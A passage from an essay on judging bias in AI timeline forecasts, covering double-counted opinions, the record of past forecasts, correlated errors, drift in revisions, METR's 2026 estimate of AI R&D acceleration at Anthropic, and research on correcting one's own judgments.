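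Ten published forecasts may represent fewer than ten independent opinions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed long-term risks in teams. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), when teams argued for early dates, they cited Ajeya Cotra's model and the forecasts of Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, and noted that other forecasts had recently moved earlier. Averaging Cotra's date with the tournament's therefore counts some of her opinion twice.

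For example, Ana gives the milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2030. Ben's own evidence suggests 50%, but he gives Ana's opinion equal weight and publishes 35%. The invented forecaster, who is also at 50%, averages the three stated numbers and gets 35%. Averaging the three people's separate opinions would have given 40%. Ana's opinion gets half of the weight instead of a third because Ben's published number already includes it.

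Discussion can also make agreement look like better evidence than it is. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI specialists who answered the same question grew by 35%. If the roughly thirty superforecasters persuaded one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among thirty people who forecast independently.

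Forecasters can reduce double counting by publishing forecasts that they haven't adjusted toward other people's. For this reason, one forecaster who gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years says he usually states a number close to his unadjusted view. Adjusting would make his median somewhat later, but it would also raise his probability of a very early date, because taking other people's views into account widens the forecast. He admits that he can't completely separate his own view from other people's, since it comes from talking to many of them.

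Copying may have been rarer in the past. In a forum discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, also titled *How We're Predicting AI*, one commenter had the impression from the data that predictors hardly ever cited each other and that many dates seemed to be individual guesses. Even if those guesses were more independent than today's forecasts, independence alone didn't make them accurate.

### The record before ChatGPT

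In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass his test about 30% of the time, which did not happen. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions of human-level AI that had failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Armstrong's summary of that paper lists "the general overconfidence of experts" and the superiority of models over expert judgment among its lessons.

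These failures don't show whether past forecasters were too early on the whole. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be proved wrong only when its date passes, so every proven error is a forecast that was too early. A 1970 forecast that AI would take 300 years may also be badly wrong, but nobody can count it as an error yet.

Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 is the best-known forecast that now looks too late. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the brain. She then estimated how fast developers' access to computation was growing and when it would be enough. Her median estimate was around 2050.

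Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Cotra's model has held up well. She was about right on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers train an equally good AI with less computation. She assumed about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put it at about 200%.

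Differences in the rate of algorithmic improvement compound over time. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computation behind the largest systems grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. If algorithms also improve by 30% a year, the total gain is about 4.7 times a year, and a millionfold increase takes about nine years. If they improve by 200% a year, the total gain is nearly 11 times a year, and the same increase takes less than six years.

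Correcting a forecast can make it worse, as Cotra's mistake shows. Her main source had measured how much less computation it took each year to match an old image-recognition program, and its figures imply progress of about 68% a year. She suspected that this was too fast for AGI, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear score, so she lowered it, which moved her further from the right answer. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching the old program was an easy task. Cotra had also written that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

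By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. One of the assumptions behind her original date has proved wrong, which is better evidence against it than the earlier dates other forecasters now give. Unlike Turing's date, her original date could still turn out to be right, because AGI hasn't arrived.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, gave even later dates. Their median was 2060 for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test under hostile questioning, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old video game. The AI specialists' median was 2046. When the institute put the superforecasters' own estimates into Cotra's model, the model gave a median of about 2080 for AI that transforms the economy.

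These forecasts will be hard to score even after their dates arrive, because they depend on how AGI is defined. The superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to be a full substitute for human labour.

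### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' short-range forecasts with what happened over the eighteen months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

| Who | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
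|---|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters | When METR's 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
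| AI researchers | When AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2026, with the qualifications below |

Todd's own forecasts for two difficult tests were also far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

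The heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too early, and only slightly. According to Todd, someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Company heads are the most strongly selected group and the most strongly rewarded for early dates, so if selection had added decades to their error, their short forecasts should have been much worse. But any group that always expects fast progress will score well in a period of fast progress, just as the sceptics of 1970 scored well in the AI winter.

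*AI 2027* also did well. Todd reports that, by the AI Futures Project's own grading, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places 20 months after its publication would take 22 to 29 months. This lag isn't evidence of bias in its authors' forecasts, because their median dates were later than the scenario's.

Todd is not a neutral judge. He founded 80,000 Hours, wrote its article arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030, and was answering people who had accused him of believing company hype. But he included his own failures, and most of the outcomes are public numbers.

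### Which mathematical results have survived checking

The largest error in the table concerns mathematics, and scoring it requires care about what AI has proved. Forecasters often ask about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem of this kind. The estimate in the survey Todd quotes, from a year later, was about 2054.

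The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected it sooner. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore or dismiss such statements. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

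The first claim came on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean version and the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the claim.

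OpenAI's next claim, announced in October, was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The claim covers only half of a problem, and the other half remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, on a committee that OpenAI had convened, accepted the proof on 10 November. The 1,147-page written proof is still secret.

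The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has the strongest verification. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after volunteers had confirmed that the code runs, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* explains that the proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers had unnoticed bugs.

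Alpöge and a colleague also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it. The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

How wrong the forecasters were depends on which question they were asked. The expert panel's question covers AI that substantially helps, and the Riemann proof clearly meets that standard. It fits the researchers' question less clearly, because they were asked about AI solving a problem and Alpöge directed the work. He chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own command of the subject. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits the researchers' question better but has been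 checked less. Either way, AI succeeded decades before the researchers' median forecast.

The 28-year error is less extreme than it sounds, because a median of 2054 still leaves some probability for 2026. If a typical researcher's uncertainty was as wide as the invented forecaster's, a median wait of about 29 years implies a 5% chance of success within two years, so the error was bad but not absurd.

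Superforecasters were surprised again soon afterwards. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can date. They distinguished problems that yield to hard work and money from those that need a new insight, and thought people could forecast solutions only to the first kind. Todd had expected a similar gap between solving test problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics, at least, the gap turned out to be small.

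### Benchmarks and real work

Most of the outcomes that came early are test scores, but the invented forecaster's milestone is about replacing people at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses figures from inside two AI companies to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

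Naam also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete more than a hundredfold, while Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. Both can be right, because the grading Todd cites covers the overall pace of events, and Naam compares one of the scenario's charts with work that AI finished inside companies.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, and an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's figure for OpenAI is also higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for impossible or ambiguous tasks and for faulty tools. The figures come from only two companies, since Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

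The objection would push the early-leaning estimate later. A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double nearly 13 times to reach a work-year. At four months per doubling, it would get there in early 2031, compared with mid-2029 when starting from METR's 3 hours. The delay grows if the horizon also doubles more slowly on real tasks than on METR's, as Naam believes. But a work-year may be too strict a threshold for real tasks. Forecasters chose such a long horizon partly because they knew that METR's tasks were easier than real ones, so applying it to real tasks counts the same difficulty twice.

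Naam's objection doesn't account for the whole record. The companies' customers paid them money, and the Riemann proof is a result that mathematicians wanted. But neither is much evidence about whether a company could do without programmers. Someone who underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath and overestimated how fast offices would use AI would need a later date for this milestone, even if a scorer who looked only at test results would recommend an earlier one.

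### Ten errors with one cause

Suppose the newsletter made ten predictions about AI for 2026, and all ten were too late. The ten errors may have one cause, so they could be weaker evidence of a bias toward late dates than they appear. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. A person who does that will be late on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once.

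Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For n questions, each with error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m unrelated questions it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that the n related ones are worth:

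m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent questions. Adding more questions hardly helps, because even a thousand at that correlation are equivalent to slightly less than 2 independent ones.

Whether errors are related greatly affects what a forecaster can conclude from them. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds that their forecasts lean late, and that one late error of this size would double those odds. Ten unrelated errors of this size would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1. If the errors are related, the odds double only once per independent question. This rule is exact if the errors follow a bell curve.

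| Correlation between errors | Independent questions | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a late lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 70% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, so 0.5 is an assumption. But it is unlikely to be near zero, because faster progress raises nearly every score together. For the same reason, although superforecasters, experts and the public all expected progress later than it came, their errors cover the same eighteen months and are much closer to one test than to three.

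The forecaster may also have already corrected for a shared cause. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If the newsletter's predictions were too late because they assumed a return to the slow trend, and the forecast of 50% by the end of 2030 already assumes the fast trend, moving that forecast earlier would correct the same error twice.

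The forecaster can learn more from their record by scoring predictions that could fail for different reasons, such as one about a mathematics test, one about how many programmers a large company employs, and one about the price of computer chips. If the correlation between the errors in these predictions is only 0.1, the three provide as much information as 2.5 independent questions, which is more than the newsletter's ten provide.

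## Looking for predictable drift in one's own revisions

Forecasters can also check their own past revisions long before the milestone arrives. Even an unbiased forecaster's dates tend to move later until it does. Critics who see someone's dates keep moving later often conclude that the person was biased toward early dates from the start, and they may be right, but the direction of the revisions isn't enough to show it.

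### The average of tomorrow's forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2030, but expects to say 40% a year from now. They already believe whatever makes them expect the drop, so they should say 40% today. For a fixed event, an unbiased forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

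In the checks for wishes, a report about AI maintaining a large product would raise the forecast from 50% to 75%, and its absence would lower it to 33⅓%. The overall chance of the report is 40%, halfway between the 60% if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 and the 20% if it doesn't:

40% × 75% + 60% × 33⅓% = 30% + 20% = 50%

An unbiased forecast can be more likely to fall than to rise, if the rise would be larger. Counting how often someone has moved in each direction is therefore a poor check for bias. A person who has lowered a probability nine times in a row may be unbiased, if the tenth change could be a large increase.

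The rule holds only if the event stays the same. "Within five years" is a different event every year, and "AGI" becomes a different event if the forecaster changes its definition.

### Why median dates slip

A median date doesn't follow this rule. Suppose the invented forecaster gives a 20% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 30% chance between then and the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%, so the median moves later.

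The new median is the date that splits the remaining 80% in half, which is where the original curve reached 20% + 40% = 60%. On a bell curve, 60% lies 0.253 standard deviations above the middle, so the wait from the end of 2026 is 4 × e^(0.253 × 1.647), or about 6.07 years. The median has moved from the end of 2030 to January 2033. The same calculation for later years gives:

| No arrival by the end of | Chance by the end of 2030 | Median date |
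|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | end of 2030 |
| 2027 | 37.5% | January 2033 |
| 2028 | 25% | March 2035 |
| 2029 | 12% | March 2037 |
| 2030 | 0% | February 2039 |

The median slips by about two years every year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The original 50% already allowed for this. It was the average of a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive in 2027, raising the probability to 100%, and an 80% chance that it wouldn't, lowering the probability to 37.5%. A forecaster sees the date recede only if the milestone hasn't arrived, and so never sees the 20% of cases in which the probability rises.

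An unbiased forecaster could keep saying that AI is twenty years away, as in the old joke. Someone who gives AI the same 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median about twenty years ahead.

So a forecast date that keeps moving later is weak evidence that the forecast leaned early. If the right chance for 2027 had been 10% instead of 20%, the chance of the year passing without the milestone would have been 90% instead of 80%. Seeing the year pass without it therefore multiplies the odds of an early lean by only 1.125. An uneventful 2028 was similarly weak evidence about the distress hypothesis.

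A critic can do better by comparing the actual slip with the expected one. If the forecaster's median at the end of 2027 were the end of 2035, about three of the five years' slip would need another explanation, such as bad news for AI or an earlier mistake. A large set of short-term forecasts would help even more. If someone gave 20% to each of fifty unrelated events and only two happened, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased forecaster would see two or fewer happen less than one time in 500.

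### Measuring how much a forecast moves

Forecasters can also err by reacting too much or too little to news in either direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the no-drift rule into a test for this. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For an unbiased forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

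If a forecast moves from p to q, and q equals p on average, then the average of (q − p)² equals the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Expanding each expression and replacing the average of q with p gives the average of q² minus p² in both cases.

Suppose the newsletter has given four successive probabilities that AI will pass a certain difficult test by the end of 2028: 40%, 25%, 45% and 70%. The changes are −0.15, +0.20 and +0.25, so the movement is 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Uncertainty fell by only 0.03, from 0.24 to 0.21. The movement was about four times the fall in uncertainty, and the two should be equal on average, so this looks like overreaction.

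But it proves nothing, because total movement and the total fall in uncertainty need to match only on average. If AI then passes the test, the forecast moves from 70% to 100% and total movement becomes 0.215, slightly less than the total fall in uncertainty of 0.24. If it fails, total movement becomes 0.615. The same four forecasts would therefore suggest slight underreaction if AI passes and strong overreaction if it fails.

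Over many forecasts, people who overreact move too much, because they keep reversing part of their last change, while people who underreact move too little, because they stay near their starting point for too long. The table follows three people who all start at 50%, through the report on AI maintaining a product and on until they learn whether the milestone arrived by the end of 2030.

| Forecaster | After the report | After no report | Average movement | Fall in uncertainty |
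|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 75% | 33% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overreacts | 90% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Underreacts | 60% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Even these fairly large errors are hard to detect. The overreacting forecaster would need about 42 unrelated questions for their average excess to reach twice its standard error, and the underreacting one would need about 49 for their average shortfall to do the same. Questions about AI progress are seldom unrelated, so adding more of them helps little, as with the newsletter's ten predictions. A forecaster using this test would do better to include questions on other subjects, such as elections, though people may react differently to AI news.

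The test also reveals little about whether an initial forecast was too high, because it measures reactions to news. A hypothetical forecaster who says 50% whenever the right answer is 30%, and then waits for the outcome, passes it. The final change from 50% is 50 percentage points either way, so movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25.

To check their revisions for predictable drift, forecasters need a log of their probabilities for events with fixed dates and fixed definitions. They should update it at regular intervals, because someone who adds an entry only after exciting news will leave out the quiet months in which the forecast should have moved back. Published histories of AI forecasts rarely meet these conditions, since most list medians rather than probabilities.

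### Cotra's update of 2022

Ajeya Cotra's revision is an exception, because she gave probabilities for the same year twice. In 2020 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% (transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). In August 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, she raised that chance to about 35%, which roughly tripled the odds.

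A rise from 15% to 35% isn't suspicious in itself, because an unbiased forecaster who starts at 15% can reach 35% at some point up to 43% of the time (15/35). If it happened more often, the average of the later forecasts would be above 15%.

Her reasons reveal more than the size of the change. Some came from new evidence. AI had kept improving as developers trained larger models, and surprisingly fast in some areas. Other reasons came from further thought. She now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research and so speed up everything else. She also thought it more plausible that such an AI could learn from short tasks, which take much less computation to train on.

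Only the first kind fits the no-drift rule neatly. Lowering the bar partly changes the event being forecast, so some of the rise may not reflect a change of mind about the original event. The argument about short tasks was at least partly available in 2020. A forecaster whose forecast keeps moving earlier after further thought should ask whether more thought would move it earlier again and, if so, move it now.

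### Eight years of the AI Futures Project

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have published a much longer history. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median for AGI of roughly 2070. His median moved to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. Eli Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, moving earlier five times in a row.

Lifland chose 2060 partly to correct for bias. AI Futures Project records that in 2021 he generally assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased toward early dates, or selected for expecting them. That assumption may have been true, but a year later he wrote that he had still badly underestimated progress on two AI tests, and he moved his forecast to 2050.

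The table continues from 2025. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
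|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
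| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men's dates moved later during 2025, but some of that change would have come from a year passing without AGI, not from correcting an early lean. Kokotajlo's date moved by about three and a half years in one year. If his uncertainty had been as wide as the invented forecaster's, the passing year alone would have moved a median of mid-2027 to August 2029, more than half of the way. If his uncertainty had been half as wide, the year would have moved the median only to late 2027. Nobody can tell from the medians alone how much of the change needs another explanation.

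They did have other reasons. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved its dates for the automated coder one to two years earlier, mostly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than expected. It also gave a little weight to respected researchers at AI companies, who still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did and had repeated this in private. It moved its dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier too.

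The August change was smaller. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group described its dates as slightly earlier and its methods as much better. Time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers all implied similar dates. But the group also began to assume the fastest feasible progress, so anyone who had previously allowed for government intervention would now give an earlier date even if they were no more impressed by AI.

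*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the three forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when they chose the model's inputs. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, although Lifland did look at those of one simplified model. That kind of bias would make them revise a forecast too little, leaving more of the change to a later revision.

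### METR's report on Anthropic

The later revision came in November. METR staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' test scores, data on computing power, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

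The main measure was an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

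The estimate depends on some debatable choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

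Readers can't judge most of this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes him as adding that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason.

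### New evidence or a late correction

An unbiased forecaster should sometimes make a sudden change like this. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Suppose he thought that such an acceleration would raise the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 from 50% to 90%. His forecast would then need to fall only to about 48% in the other 96% of cases to average 50%. A forecaster can therefore expect long periods of slight decline and a rare leap, with no drift on average.

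It is hard to decide how far to revise a forecast when the model behind it has predicted wrongly. Lifland and colleagues kept their model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. The rest gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But if today's situation was very unlikely under a model, the few simulated futures that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

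Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks much of the change came late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that anyone who made a major update because of METR's report had probably made a mistake before it. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and another of about 1.7 with a smaller model. METR's estimate of 1.9 was only slightly higher. Mowshowitz himself made only minor updates.

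Anthropic's August report also supports him. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Readers of the public version could have guessed that the acceleration was large, but not how close to two the company thought it was. In a review of the report's section on automated research, METR (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

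The AI Futures Project has a partial defence, because it made its previous forecast in mid-August, before Anthropic published the estimate of 1.5. When a group revises its dates every few months, evidence that accumulated gradually will show up as a jump, even if its members noticed each piece on time. The 4% figure is harder to excuse, because it was less than three months old.

In a second post, Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He calls the earlier dates "directionally correct" but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

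Research on how people update doesn't settle whether he is right. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If METR's report was strong evidence, even the November dates may not have moved far enough, but if it added little to what Anthropic had already published, they may have moved too far. The finding is also weak evidence against the idea that forecasters ignored Anthropic's earlier, weaker hints, since people usually overreact to such hints.

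Of the two criticisms, only overreaction means that a forecaster's current number is wrong. If the correction was just late, last month's number was wrong, but the current one may be exactly right.

Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone 40% in August, and all the evidence on acceleration since then deserves a combined Bayes factor of 2. Someone who ignored Anthropic's figures and applied the whole factor in November would update late but still reach the correct 57%. Someone who applied 1.5 for Anthropic's figures and then the full 2 for METR's would count much of the same acceleration twice and reach 67%. The invented forecaster stated 50% at the end of 2026, after METR published its report, so they have no reason to update on it again.

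## Deciding whether a correction is justified

The invented forecaster now has two conflicting hints of bias. The blind judgment of Naam's figures suggested that the stated 50% leans early, while the newsletter's ten predictions for 2026 all turned out to be too late. Changing the number is worthwhile only if the new one is likely to be closer to the truth, and people who correct their own judgments often end up further away.

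### What a successful correction requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what a person needs in order to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. The person must know that the influence is there, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the judgment by that much.

People who forecast AI timelines often fail to notice that a forecast needs correcting, because they cannot feel a bias at work. Someone who checked welcome evidence too briefly remembers checking it, but not that the check was too brief. People notice bias more readily in others. In three surveys for *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In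 a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading that people tend to rate themselves this way. In a final study, people gave self-serving explanations of their test results and saw the bias in a peer's explanation but not in their own.

These results don't show whether people are too lenient with themselves, too quick to see bias in others, or both. A newsletter writer who thinks that company heads are biased toward early timelines, but that newsletter writers aren't, should doubt that difference. But they shouldn't assume that they are as biased as they think company heads are.

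People can be selective about which biases they correct. A programmer who would welcome a later date has a reason to look for biases that make forecasts too early, and will find several plausible ones. Correcting only for those is also motivated reasoning, but it is hard to spot because it looks like self-criticism.

For an AI forecaster, the hardest conditions to meet are knowing the direction and size of the bias. The forecaster has motives to predict both earlier and later dates, and neither Meikle's experiments on dread nor the gaps AI Impacts found between groups of forecasters give a reliable estimate of the bias in years.

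A correction makes a forecast more accurate only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the bias. If a forecast is one year too early, moving it eighteen months later leaves it six months too late, which is an improvement, but moving it three years later leaves it two years too late, which doubles the error.

The last condition, being able to adjust, can take more than changing the number. If a wish has affected which evidence the forecaster examined, a new number doesn't replace the checks they skipped. In the earlier example of one-sided checking, someone who knew exactly what had gone wrong could divide the odds by 2.25. Anyone else would have to go back and check the welcome evidence, which would remove the need for a correction.

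### Corrections based on a theory of the bias

Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a possible bias. According to their summary, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), some warnings eliminated the bias, some had no effect, and others made people adjust too little or too much. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize that something arbitrary made them think about kindness, they tend to overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than if they had never been thinking about it.

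Richard Petty and Duane Wegener explain such results by arguing that people correct for what they believe a bias has done. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1993), they write that earlier researchers seemed to assume that a context pulls judgments toward itself, so that correcting means moving away from it. But a context can also push judgments away. An ordinary seaside town may seem dull after a description of a tropical island, and correcting for that means rating the town higher.

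Wegener and Petty (1995) asked people which way they thought one set of things would affect their ratings of another. They also had people make such ratings, with or without an instruction to keep the first set from influencing their answers. Those given the instruction moved their ratings against the bias they expected, so they corrected in opposite directions when they expected opposite biases. If people are wrong about the bias, the correction adds an error, and if there was no bias, it creates one.

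AI forecasters have made corrections of this kind. Lifland's 2060 median and Cotra's lowered estimate of algorithmic progress both rested partly on reasonable theories of bias, but progress was faster than either forecaster had assumed.

### Hand-made adjustments to sales forecasts

The best field evidence on adjusting forecasts by hand comes from business. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, a computer forecast every product's sales from past sales, and staff then changed the forecasts they thought were wrong. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at every company except the retailer.

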